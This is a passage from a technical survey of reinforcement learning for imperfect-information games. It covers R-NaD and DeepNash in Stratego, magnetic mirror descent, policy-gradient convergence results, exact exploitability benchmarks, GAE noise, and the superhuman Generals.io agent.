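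The remedy is to charge players for departing from a fixed reference policy. When a player with policy π and reference μ chooses action a, and the opponent with policy π′ and reference μ′ chooses b, the player's reward becomes

r(a, b) − α ln(π(a)/μ(a)) + α ln(π′(b)/μ′(b))

α sets the strength of the penalty. The R-NaD papers write it as η, which other papers use for the step size. Suppose α is 0.2 and the reference policy chooses heads half the time. A player who chooses heads 80% of the time loses 0.094 points each time they choose heads and gains 0.183 each time they choose tails, an average loss of 0.039. The opponent gains whatever the player loses, and vice versa, so the game remains zero-sum.

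Because the penalty depends on the player's own policy, it stops the policies from cycling around the equilibrium. In matching pennies, with a reference policy that plays heads and tails equally, the divergence from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), where t is the time spent learning. With α = 0.2, it halves within about 3.5 units of time, which is less than one cycle takes without the penalty. Perolat and colleagues proved exponential convergence of this kind for two-player zero-sum games in general, and for some games with more players, such as those whose payoffs split into separate zero-sum games between pairs of players.

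However, the players converge to the equilibrium of the modified game. An even reference leaves the equilibrium of matching pennies unchanged, but most references shift it. A larger α speeds up convergence but moves the solution further from the original equilibrium.

### Moving the reference

R-NaD removes this error by solving a series of modified games. Once the players' policies settle in one game, they become the references for the next. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues illustrate this in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with matching pennies, using α = 0.2 and a deliberately bad first reference in which both players almost always choose heads. The table shows that reference and their first solution, followed by three more rounds of the same calculation. Exploitability is the sum of both players' gains.

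| Policies | Player one, heads | Player two, heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| First solution | 0.896 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
| Second solution | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Third solution | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fourth solution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In each round, the divergence from the equilibrium to the players' policies falls by at least the divergence between the new solution and the old reference. The process can therefore stop only when the solution equals the reference. No player is then penalized, so the solution is an equilibrium of the original game.

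The 2020 paper proves this for games in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, and conjectures it for all other games, which include Kuhn poker and most games of interest. The proof also assumes that the players solve each modified game exactly.

In games with several moves, the theorem on moving references divides the penalty at each position by the probability that the opponent and chance lead there. If they reach a position once in a million games, the penalty there is a million times larger, the kind of correction that made DREAM's estimates noisy. For two-player zero-sum games, Perolat and colleagues also give a penalty without the division. With a fixed reference, the policy still converges under this penalty, but the guaranteed speed of convergence is multiplied by the smallest probability with which the opponent and chance reach any information state.

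In Leduc poker, they trained networks with an undivided penalty whose strength fell from 1 to 0.05. The last policy had an exploitability of 0.10, counting both players' gains, compared with 0.12 for NFSP's average policy. With too little regularization, training could diverge. Changing the reference every 75,000 steps let the networks converge even with a strong penalty, so the result depended less on the choice of strength.

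### Stratego

Stratego is a two-player game on a board of 10 by 10 squares, with two lakes that no piece can enter. Each player has 40 pieces and places them in secret on the nearest four rows. Six Bombs and a Flag cannot move, and the other pieces have ranks from the Spy (1) to the Marshal (10). Players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. When a piece attacks another, the players reveal both pieces and remove the weaker one, or both if the ranks are equal. A Spy that attacks the Marshal wins, and only Miners can remove Bombs. A player wins by capturing the Flag or all the opponent's movable pieces.

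Perolat and colleagues cite a count of about 10^535 positions in Stratego's game tree, compared with 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for no-limit hold'em. A Stratego player has to consider 10^66 possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, compared with about 1,000 possible pairs of private cards in two-player hold'em. Liu and colleagues estimate that one pass of external sampling, the method Deep CFR uses, would visit more than 10^200 information states. One game visits at most about 4,000.

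### How DeepNash trains

DeepNash learns only from games against itself, with a single network playing both sides. Its input describes the player's own pieces, the types each piece could still be given the moves so far, and the last 40 moves. The network outputs an estimate of the game's value and probabilities for where to place the next piece before the game starts, which piece to move, and where to move it.

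The program saves complete games and updates the network on batches of 768. For each batch, it adds the penalties to the rewards, with α = 0.2, and works backwards from the end of each game to estimate action values. The policy update, called neural replicator dynamics, adds an action's estimated value directly to the score that goes into the softmax. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies this change by the action's current probability, so it is slow to bring back an action that has become rare.

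The program changes the reference every 10,000 updates at first and less often later. It blends the old and new references during the first half of each stage so that the rewards do not jump. After a fixed number of updates, it takes the current policy as the solution without checking that learning has settled. Training took 7.21 million updates on 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips, with 768 nodes updating the network and 256 playing games.

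The softmax function gives every legal move at least a small probability, including terrible ones. If a player has a 0.1% chance of a fatal blunder on each move, the chance of making at least one in 1,000 moves is 63%. Opponents who noticed this could make waiting moves until the blunder came. DeepNash therefore ends its training with a fine-tuning stage that uses simplified probabilities. It drops moves with a probability below 3% and rounds the others to multiples of 1/32, or 1/16 when choosing moves in matches. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.02 become 9/16, 5/16, 2/16 and 0.

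Perolat and colleagues also added hand-written rules for matches. Under one rule, DeepNash concludes that a piece is not the Spy if it passed up a chance to attack a known Marshal, on the assumption that a Spy would have attacked. Another rule removes a move if a two-move lookahead, even with optimistic assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces, gives a clearly worse position than the current one. The lookahead rule affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns in online matches. These two rules did not significantly improve results against a copy of DeepNash without them, but they seemed to prevent some mistakes against people.

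### DeepNash's results

DeepNash played eight existing Stratego programs. Its lowest win rate was 97.1%, over 800 games against the open-source program Demon of Ignorance. It won all 30 games against Probe, which had won the Computer Stratego World Championship three times, and all 30 against Master of the Flag, which had won it once. However, Stratego programs before DeepNash had only reached the level of human amateurs.

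The stronger evidence comes from Gravon, the largest online site for the game. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches (84%) against strong human players and placed third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. With only 50 matches, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and a coauthor of the paper, had tested successive versions and pointed out weaknesses, some of which led to the hand-written rules.

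DeepNash also learned to bluff. In one match, it chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as though it were the Marshal. The opponent attacked the Scout with its Spy and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but knew the positions of most of the opponent's strongest pieces, while its own were still hidden. Its value estimate implied a 70% chance of winning, and it won.

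None of this measures how far DeepNash is from equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues describe the method as converging to an approximate equilibrium, but they also say that nobody can compute a best response in Stratego. A program trained to beat DeepNash might have found weaknesses that players meeting it for the first time did not. DeepNash's results also date from 2022, and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a later program, Ataraxos, as superhuman at Stratego.

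### Magnetic mirror descent

In R-NaD, the penalty is part of the rewards, so an action's value includes later penalties. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, proposed a simpler method, magnetic mirror descent, which puts the penalty into the policy update instead. The new policy π is the one that maximizes

(average of q under π) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, old policy)

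Here q lists the estimated values of the actions and ρ is the reference policy, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. The α term pulls the policy towards the magnet. The last term limits the size of each step, and a larger η allows larger steps. The solution has a closed form:

new policy ∝ [old policy × ρ^(αη) × e^(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη))

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all actions must be rescaled to add up to one.

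In matching pennies, suppose player one chooses heads with probability 0.8 and player two with probability 0.6. For player one, heads is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and tails −0.2, a difference of 0.4. If α and η are both 0.5 and the magnet is the even policy, the magnet contributes the same factor to both actions and cancels from their ratio. The ratio of heads to tails starts at 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying it by e^(0.5 × 0.4) = 1.22 gives 4.89, and raising that to the power 1/1.25 gives 3.56. The new probability of heads is 3.56/4.56 = 0.78.

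Without the magnet, the ratio would stay at 4.89 and the probability would rise to 0.83. Heads is still the better action against this opponent, but following that advantage sends the players around the circle. With these step sizes, each simultaneous update near the equilibrium increases the players' distance from it by about 12% without the magnet and reduces it by about 11% with the magnet.

### Quantal response equilibrium

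When the magnet is fixed at the uniform policy, the players settle at a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Given the other player's policy, each player's policy maximizes its expected payoff plus α times its entropy, a measure of randomness. Each player therefore chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's expected payoff. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. As α shrinks towards zero, the players approach ordinary best responses.

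In a version of matching pennies that Kubicek and colleagues use, player one wins 2 points when both choose tails, 1 when both choose heads and nothing otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3. In the quantal response equilibrium with α = 0.5, player one chooses heads 53% of the time and player two 69%, and exploitability is 0.155. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 64% and 69%, and exploitability falls to 0.045. A program that keeps α fixed therefore remains exploitable however long it trains.

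The remaining error also depends on the magnet. Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the magnet has exploitability ε and the largest payoff is M, the regularized solution has an exploitability of at most ε + M√(4ε/α). A magnet with low exploitability therefore limits the error, but the bound is loose. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.2 and M = 1, it is 0.46.

In games with several moves, one can apply the definition to whole strategies or separately at each information state. The second version is called agent quantal response equilibrium, and in general it differs from the first.

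Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent converges to the quantal response equilibrium of a one-shot zero-sum game. The KL divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per update if the step size η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The example above uses the largest step size allowed, and the divergence falls by at least a fifth per update.

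They proved the same kind of result for games with several moves, but only when the algorithm works on the sequence form, which multiplies a player's own probabilities along a line of play. Both proofs assume exact values, with no sampling noise.

A neural network normally outputs probabilities at each information state instead, and there the evidence is experimental. With these probabilities stored in tables, the method converged to agent quantal response equilibria in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a tiny version of the board game Dark Hex. To approach a Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues either reduced α over time or let the magnet trail behind the current policy. Without averaging, the last policies of both variants did about as well as CFR or better, although CFR+ was still the strongest. In Leduc poker, they reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations,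 while the tabular method of the 2020 paper took 200,000. *NashPG* (2025) is another policy gradient method that refines its regularization in rounds.

The neural version of magnetic mirror descent needed only a small change to PPO, which already limits the size of each step. On 3-by-3 Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, Sokota and colleagues trained a deep Q-network for 10 million steps to exploit each finished policy. These networks won much less against magnetic mirror descent than against NFSP or PPO. But Sokota and colleagues tuned only their own method and left NFSP and PPO at their default settings, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the algorithms.

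### Policy gradients and the wrong kind of value

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates Q-values rather than the counterfactual values that CFR needs. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, both players act at random, and player one holds the queen and faces a bet after passing. Folding has a Q-value of −1 because it loses 1 chip. Its counterfactual value is −1/6 because that loss is weighted by the 1/6 probability that chance and the opponent lead to this decision. Estimating counterfactual values from complete games requires the same large corrections as in DREAM.

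Liu and colleagues use a third quantity, the trajectory Q-value, which also includes the player's own probability of having passed. Here it is −1/12. It is easy to estimate because it is weighted by how often play reaches the position. The program divides the final payoff once, by the probability of the action chosen, and records zero for actions not taken and positions not reached. These values are small at rarely visited information states, so learning there is slow, but no estimate requires dividing by a product of many probabilities.

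They also redesigned the penalty, weighting it at each information state by the probability that both players and chance lead there. A program can therefore add up the penalties at the states a game visits, again without corrections.

Their algorithm, QFR, plays one game at a time and updates only the information states along the way. Its convergence theorem requires every action to keep a minimum probability, so that play reaches every information state. It also requires small step sizes, with smaller steps for early decisions than for later ones. The value of a later decision depends on how often earlier decisions lead to it, so this frequency must change slowly enough for the later policy to adapt.

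Under these conditions, at least one of the policies produced in the first T games has a divergence from the regularized equilibrium of at most about 1/√T, times a constant that depends on the game and ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee, called best-iterate convergence, is weaker than last-iterate convergence because the final policy may not meet the bound. To find a good policy among those produced, Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability at regular intervals, which is impossible in a game like Stratego. The regularized equilibrium has an exploitability in the original game proportional to the strength of the penalty.

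In tabular experiments on four small games, with 100 repeated runs, QFR had lower exploitability in every game than magnetic mirror descent and than CFR and CFR+ with outcome sampling. BalancedFTRL did slightly better than QFR in Liar's Dice, with an exploitability of 0.167 against 0.174. The runs used the same step size at every information state, which the theorem does not allow, so QFR seems less sensitive to step size in practice than in theory.

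### Convergence of the last policy

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved the stronger result, which holds for the last policy. Policy gradient methods follow the slope of the payoff upward, so they can get stuck where the slope is zero. In a game with several moves, that can happen far from the best policy. If a player always folds at the first decision, changing the policy for later decisions doesn't affect the payoff, so the slope for those decisions is zero even if the policy there is terrible.

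Their key observation is that a player's payoff is a linear function of the sequence form, where false resting points cannot exist. If play reaches every information state often enough, the same is true of the probabilities that the program adjusts. With a penalty added, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best response is then at most a constant times the square of the slope, so the slope can be zero only at the best response.

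Before each game, with probability γ, each player picks one of its own information states at random. It plays the actions that lead there, then returns to its policy. This ensures that play reaches every information state. As in QFR, every action keeps a minimum probability, ε₀. The players update in turn, and one learns faster than the other. The fast learner stays close to a best response, so the slow one is in effect improving its result against a best-responding opponent. This avoids cycling without any argument about regret or averages.

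Three versions of the method reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with their last policy. The simplest adjusts probabilities directly, and another adjusts the scores that go into a softmax function. The third uses the natural policy gradient, which is closely related to PPO and measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. In the matching pennies example above, with the same α and η, the natural policy gradient update also moves the probability of heads from 0.8 to 0.78.

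The number of updates each version needs to get within ε of equilibrium is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/ε₀, 1/γ, the number of actions and 2^D, where D is the depth of the game tree. The first two also need a batch of games at every update, and the batch size has the same kind of bound. Kalogiannis and Farina point out that 2^D is polynomial in the size of the game, because a tree's depth normally grows only with the logarithm of its size. But a Stratego game under DeepNash's rules can last 2,000 moves, and 2^2000 is about 10^602. On Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small Dark Hex board, variants of the natural policy gradient that weakened the penalty over time or moved the reference compared well with CFR and magnetic mirror descent.

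### From tables to trained networks

Both proofs are for the tabular case, where each information state has its own numbers. In a neural network, all information states share the same parameters, so an update that improves play in one position can worsen it in another. The proofs don't account for this or for the errors of a value network.

DeepNash's training also differs from the methods in the proofs. It relies on its own policy to reach the positions that matter, without detours to random information states. The proofs require every action to keep a minimum probability, whereas DeepNash's fine-tuning sets small probabilities to zero. Its network also learns for both players at the same time, instead of updating them in turn at different speeds.

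Kalogiannis and Farina describe parts of their analysis as loose and expect that others can improve the rates. They would also like guarantees that do not need large batches. For neural networks, the only direct evidence of convergence so far is measured exploitability, which requires games small enough to compute an exact best response.

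## Which methods are least exploitable when it can be measured exactly, 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, most papers on neural methods gave exact exploitability only for very small games. Researchers had computed it for a few much larger games, including limit hold'em, but little of the software was public. Rudolph and colleagues then published software that measures exploitability exactly in five games with millions of information states, and used it to compare seven algorithms. Ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO, which most researchers in the field had dismissed, were the least exploitable. Work from 2026 has improved these methods and found games where they perform poorly.

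### Why researchers dismissed policy gradients

In papers on hidden-information games after 2016, PPO usually appeared only as a weak baseline. Policy gradient methods without regularization circle the equilibrium or drift away from it, which seemed to justify this treatment. But PPO's entropy bonus and limit on update size act much like the two penalties in magnetic mirror descent, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had failed in earlier papers because of its settings.

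The main suspected cause was the entropy coefficient, which sets the weight of the bonus and plays the same role as α in magnetic mirror descent. Seven widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. In the 2025 runs, policy gradient methods had the lowest average exploitability with values between 0.05 and 0.2, so a researcher who ran PPO with a library's defaults used a coefficient at least five times too small. Few people would have thought to try such large values, which are unusual in single-player tasks, and researchers who expect a baseline to fail have little reason to keep tuning it.

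### Why the belief was hard to test

Exact exploitability is difficult to program efficiently for a large game, so most researchers reported it only for tiny ones. In the earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues list, no game with an exact figure had more than 24,576 information states, and the most common was Leduc poker, with 936 (or 288 if suits are ignored). A learner visits each of Leduc's information states many times, and success means getting the probabilities at each one almost exactly right. In a large game, it has to play sensibly in positions it has never seen, so a ranking of methods on Leduc may not carry over. Good measurements are still scarce. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) presents a fast library of ten hidden-information games, but measures exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker and uses win rates or chips won for the other eight.

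In larger games, researchers often relied on matches between programs, which can rank policies wrongly. For example, suppose three rock-paper-scissors players each have a different favorite move, which they play 60% of the time, and play the other two moves 20% of the time each. The paper player beats the rock player by an average of 0.16 points per game, and scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors by the same margin. If the scissors player is the only test opponent, the rock player scores higher than the equilibrium policy, which breaks even. But a best response wins 0.4 points per game from the rock player and nothing from the equilibrium policy. Tuning a policy against the scissors player makes it even more exploitable, because the highest-scoring policy is to play rock every time, which always loses to paper.

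Another option is to train an opponent against the frozen policy, as Steinberger and colleagues did for DREAM. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach for two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, and computes exact best responses only for small random games stored in tables. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues made trained opponents stronger by combining them with tree search. Local best response, the poker program used to test ARMAC, needs no training.

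All of these methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so they can rank two policies in the wrong order. If a trained opponent wins 0.1 points per game from one policy and 0.2 from another, the first may still be more exploitable, but its weakness was harder for the opponent to find.

### Five larger games

Rudolph and colleagues chose games far larger than Leduc but still small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In their version of Liar's Dice, two players each secretly roll two five-sided dice. They take turns making ever higher claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one calls the other a liar.

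The other four games are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on nine-cell boards without seeing the opponent's pieces. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other the left and right edges. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another in the classical versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones. The table gives the value of each game to player one, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

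| Game | Information states | Game states | Value to player one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.550 |

The calculation uses the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree. The program converts both policies to this form and computes the expected payoff of every sequence of one player's actions against the other player's policy. It then works backwards through the information states, choosing the best action at each. The payoff table is too large to store, so the program regenerates pieces of it as needed. Computing a best response on a 24-core processor takes 11 seconds in Liar's Dice and 27 to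 47 seconds in the board games. On the same machine, OpenSpiel's routine ran out of memory in all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 runs

The comparison included NFSP, which is based on fictitious play; PSRO, which is based on double oracle; ESCHER, which is based on CFR; and R-NaD, which was used to train DeepNash. The three generic policy gradient methods were PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that adds separate phases for training the value estimate.

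For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random configurations by multiplying most default settings by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. They ran each configuration three times for 10 million steps, with the same network size for every method. They then reran the best five with ten new random seeds each, because the best of 50 noisy results is likely to be partly luck. The tuning took 5,250 runs and the final evaluation 1,750, which together used more than 345,000 processor hours.

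PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent were the least exploitable, at about the same level. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in some cases but were usually more exploitable. ESCHER was much more exploitable in all five games.

PSRO did badly in abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe. In classical Dark Hex, several of its configurations found an exact equilibrium with some random seeds but not others. This game suits PSRO unusually well because player one has a deterministic policy that always wins, so an equilibrium requires no mixing and player two's policy does not matter. Even there, PSRO's median exploitability over the 50 tuning configurations was 1, meaning a best-responding opponent wins every game. When Rudolph and colleagues trained each of PSRO's responses up to 20 times longer, the results got worse, probably because fewer responses then fit into 10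 million steps.

The ranking was similar when the algorithms played against one another and against a near-equilibrium policy. The generic policy gradient methods matched or beat the rest.

Their runs with exact tabular methods help explain why NFSP trailed. After 512 iterations, fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability of 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe, 0.19 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. A neural version adds its own errors to this slow convergence. Discounted CFR, also tabular, reached about 0.001 or less in all four board games.

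Policy gradients were the least exploitable neural methods, but a table is still much better wherever the game fits in one. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of magnetic mirror descent against the original results, trained opponents won about 0.14 points per game from it in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, so its true exploitability is at least that high.

### How far the result reaches

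Rudolph and colleagues call their idea the policy gradient hypothesis and say they have not established it. Four of their five games are alike, and the ranking of methods varied somewhat even among those five. They tested the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of newer variants exist. They did not test DREAM, so ESCHER was the only method from the CFR family.

The tuning was also uneven. The default entropy coefficient for the three generic policy gradient methods came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, which had used two of the same games, while NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. The search changed each setting by at most a factor of eight, so it could miss good values if the defaults were too far from them. Rudolph and colleagues expected the older methods to lose, and they published their code and the results of every run so that others could check for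 bias. Preliminary experiments suggested that all seven algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps, so a longer comparison might rank them differently.

Later papers on the older families leave the question open. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* compares its neural CFR methods with two policy gradient methods from 2018, but not with PPO or magnetic mirror descent. The 2018 methods reached an exploitability of 0.01 in Kuhn poker but did poorly in more complex games. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes a version of PSRO that builds its final mixture by regret minimization and had the lowest exploitability in the paper's comparison. That comparison covered Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player, but none of the five larger games.

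The 2025 ranking also held in a different kind of game. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compares several methods on a three-round auction for a company, with about 6,655 states, and measures exact exploitability over five seeds. PPG reached 0.0007, with consistent results across seeds. PPO averaged 0.031 but varied by almost as much from seed to seed. A basic deep policy gradient method levelled off near 0.37, and NFSP did not converge within the budget. Exact CFR reached 0.0069 in the time allowed and would have gone lower with more time. These scores are for an average of the policies from the end of training, so they do not show how exploitable the last policy was. The large gap between PPG and PPO did not appear in the five larger games.

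### Noise in PPO's advantage estimates

PPO can be improved because it usually relies on generalized advantage estimation (GAE) to decide which actions did better than expected. Fan and Farina (2026) showed in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that when players randomize their actions, this estimate contains noise that training cannot remove.

GAE uses a critic that estimates the value V of each position. After each move, it computes how much better the new position is than the old one:

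δ = reward + V(new position) − V(old position)

The estimated advantage of an action is the δ of that move plus the δ of every later move, with the weight shrinking by a factor λ at each step:

advantage ≈ δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate depends entirely on the critic, so it includes the critic's errors. With λ = 1, it follows the actual result of the game, which is right on average but noisy. PPO typically uses λ = 0.95.

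In matching pennies, suppose player one has secretly chosen heads and player two, who is playing the equilibrium, chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The critic is perfect and sees both players' choices. It values the position after player one's move at 0, the same as before, so δ₀ = 0. Player two's choice then wins or loses the game for player one, so δ₁ is +1 or −1. With λ = 0.95, the estimated advantage of heads is +0.95 in half of the games and −0.95 in the other half, although the true advantage is 0.

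These errors cancel over many games, but each update uses a limited batch. In a single-player task, the noise mostly fades as the policy settles on one action, but it remains when the equilibrium requires mixing. Player two is indifferent between heads and tails because player one's choice is hidden. The critic is given that choice, so it values one action as a win and the other as a loss.

The remedy that Fan and Farina propose, Q-boosting, trains the critic to estimate the value Q of each action in each position. The value V of a position is then the average of Q under the current policy. The estimated advantage starts from Q − V for the chosen action and adds corrections of the form

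δ⁺ = reward + V(new position) − Q(old position, chosen action)

with the same weights as before. In the example, the critic already knows whether player two's choice will win or lose, so δ⁺ is 0 in both cases. The estimate is exactly 0 every time. DREAM's Q-baseline removes noise in a similar way.

Fan and Farina proved that with λ = 1, the policy gradient is correct on average even if the critic is wrong. They also proved that Q-boosting with a sufficiently accurate critic gives a smaller error than GAE with a perfect critic, if the actions at some later position differ in value. With an inaccurate critic, Q-boosting replaces one source of error with another.

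They tested PPO with this change, called variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO), on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games, running each method with five seeds. VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every baseline, including PPG, magnetic mirror descent and two forms of PPO. It used about 5% more computation.

The baselines themselves were less exploitable than in the 2025 study, perhaps partly because they trained longer. Each method played about 4.1 million games, and a game on these boards takes at least five moves, so the board-game runs had more than 20 million moves, compared with 10 million in the earlier study.

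In a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, the VRPO policy won 33 ± 19 mbb/g from the 2022 version of Slumbot, a strong program computed with CFR. Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win. Their policy did no extra computation during play and had no list of bet sizes from a precomputed strategy. VRPO also beat the previous best program in Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game. Neither result measures exploitability.

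### Useless actions and positions that are hard to reach

The entropy bonus that makes PPO work also rewards a policy for giving probability to every action, however bad. The five games in the 2025 study hardly test this drawback because they are short, most legal moves are at least reasonable, and even random play soon reaches a win or a loss.

Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, built games in which most behavior is useless. They started from Kuhn poker, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and a rock-paper-scissors game with uneven payoffs. They added a forfeit action to every decision, with a result worse than any ordinary loss. Then they replaced each decision with a short walk on a grid. The square a player stands on when time runs out determines the action, and any unmarked square means a forfeit. With ten steps and five options per step, there are almost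 10 million possible walks, most of which end in a forfeit. Any policy for the walking game corresponds to a policy for the simple game with the forfeit action, so its exploitability is still easy to compute exactly.

With a strong entropy bonus, PPO keeps wandering and forfeits. If the bonus shrinks over time, the policy eventually learns to walk to a square, but by then too little regularization is left to make it mix, and it settles near a single move. Maidment and colleagues replaced the uniform target with a copy of the network whose parameters trail behind the current ones:

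new copy = (1 − τ) × old copy + τ × current network

The penalty pulls the policy towards this copy with constant strength. Once the policy stops forfeiting, the copy gradually stops too, while the memory of recently played moves keeps the policy from committing to one of them.

In the rock-paper-scissors walking game, this method converged within 2 million steps. PPO with a linearly shrinking bonus learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps, and with a different schedule it remained highly exploitable throughout. These results are averages over 24 seeds, with settings tuned separately for each method. In the ordinary version of the game, all methods ended about equal. The trailing copy was often less exploitable than the current network.

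Changing where games begin is another way to help exploration. Lanier, Monette and colleagues start a fraction β of the training games from positions saved from earlier play and the rest from the normal beginning (*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, 2026). The saved positions should come from players who can handle the controls but don't need a good strategy. A learner can then practice the important decisions without first discovering the long series of moves that leads to them.

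In a game with hidden information, starting training games from saved positions can teach the wrong policy. Suppose the saved positions in Kuhn poker come from people who never bluff. Whenever a training game starts after player one's bet, player one holds the king, so player two learns to fold the queen every time. In the real game, player one can then always bluff with the jack and lose an average of 0.5 chips with that card instead of 1. Player one's average result over all hands would rise from a loss of 1/18 of a chip to a win of 1/9.

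Lanier and colleagues add a network input that marks whether a game began normally or from a saved position. The network can then learn different beliefs for the two cases while sharing general skills between them. In real play, the input always indicates a normal start. In their experiments on walking versions of small games, the saved positions let PPO reach low exploitability on the same budget in games where exploration is much harder, and the marker greatly reduced the bias. They generated the saved positions artificially, so the experiments do not show how well recordings of human play would cover the positions that matter. The method also needs complete saved states, including everything hidden from the players.

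### Generals.io

The largest recent test of plain policy gradients is Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, gather armies and try to capture each other's general, whose position is hidden at first. Each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Both move at the same time, every half second.

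In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with 15 million parameters using PPO and an entropy bonus. It played only against its current self and received a reward only for winning or losing, although self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. Training took seven days on four GPUs. Random play almost never captures a general, so training began with the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the distance in stages until it matched the real game.

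An earlier program by Straka and Schmid needed recorded human games, extra rewards for gaining land and armies, and a pool of past opponents to reach the top 25. Straka (2026) reports in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that the earlier program's plain self-play stage settled on all-out attack, which people who knew how to defend could beat. Straka attributes this to the small amount of training data. The new simulator runs on graphics processors and is roughly 10,000 times faster, and with that much more experience, the human games, extra rewards and opponent pool were no longer necessary.

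Two additions that took little compute helped. The program trained on only the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, because many moves come from games that are already decided. This halved the time per training round. For matches, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters, like the trailing copy in *EMAgnet*. From the 4,000th training round on, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. Near the end of training, the lead was 32 points.

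Straka's account also contains informal evidence on the noise that Fan and Farina describe. A run with λ = 0.7 was ahead for the first 70 hours, then a run with λ = 0.9 overtook it. With the lower λ, GAE relies more on the critic and picks up less noise from later moves. More data can average out that noise, but it does not remove the bias of an imperfect critic as easily.

The agent played for two months on the site's public two-player ladder, which had over 5,000 players according to Straka and Schmid, who presented the work at a 2026 ICML workshop. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against people rated 100 or higher, the strongest group, it won 110 of 158.

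By September 20, 2026, it had 189 wins and 67 losses against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 wins and 18 losses against shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating.

These matches do not measure the agent's exploitability, which nobody can compute in a game of this size. They are still stronger evidence than a short series against unprepared opponents, because both top players knew they were facing a program and Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to look for a weakness. Other developers have since built on the published simulator and agent, and Straka writes that some of their programs may already be stronger.

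## Search at play time, from poker to Stratego, 2017 to 2026

Most of the programs described so far finish learning before the first real game and then follow a stored policy, the blueprint. Test-time search improves the blueprint for the current position by doing more computation before each move. It helped Libratus and DeepStack beat poker professionals in 2017. But the search that chess programs use gives wrong answers when players hide information, and the corrected versions need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. Since 2023, researchers have also treated search as another learning update, and in 2025 a program using this approach beat the most successful human Stratego player.

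### Why chess search fails

A chess program looks a few moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This relies on each position having a single value.

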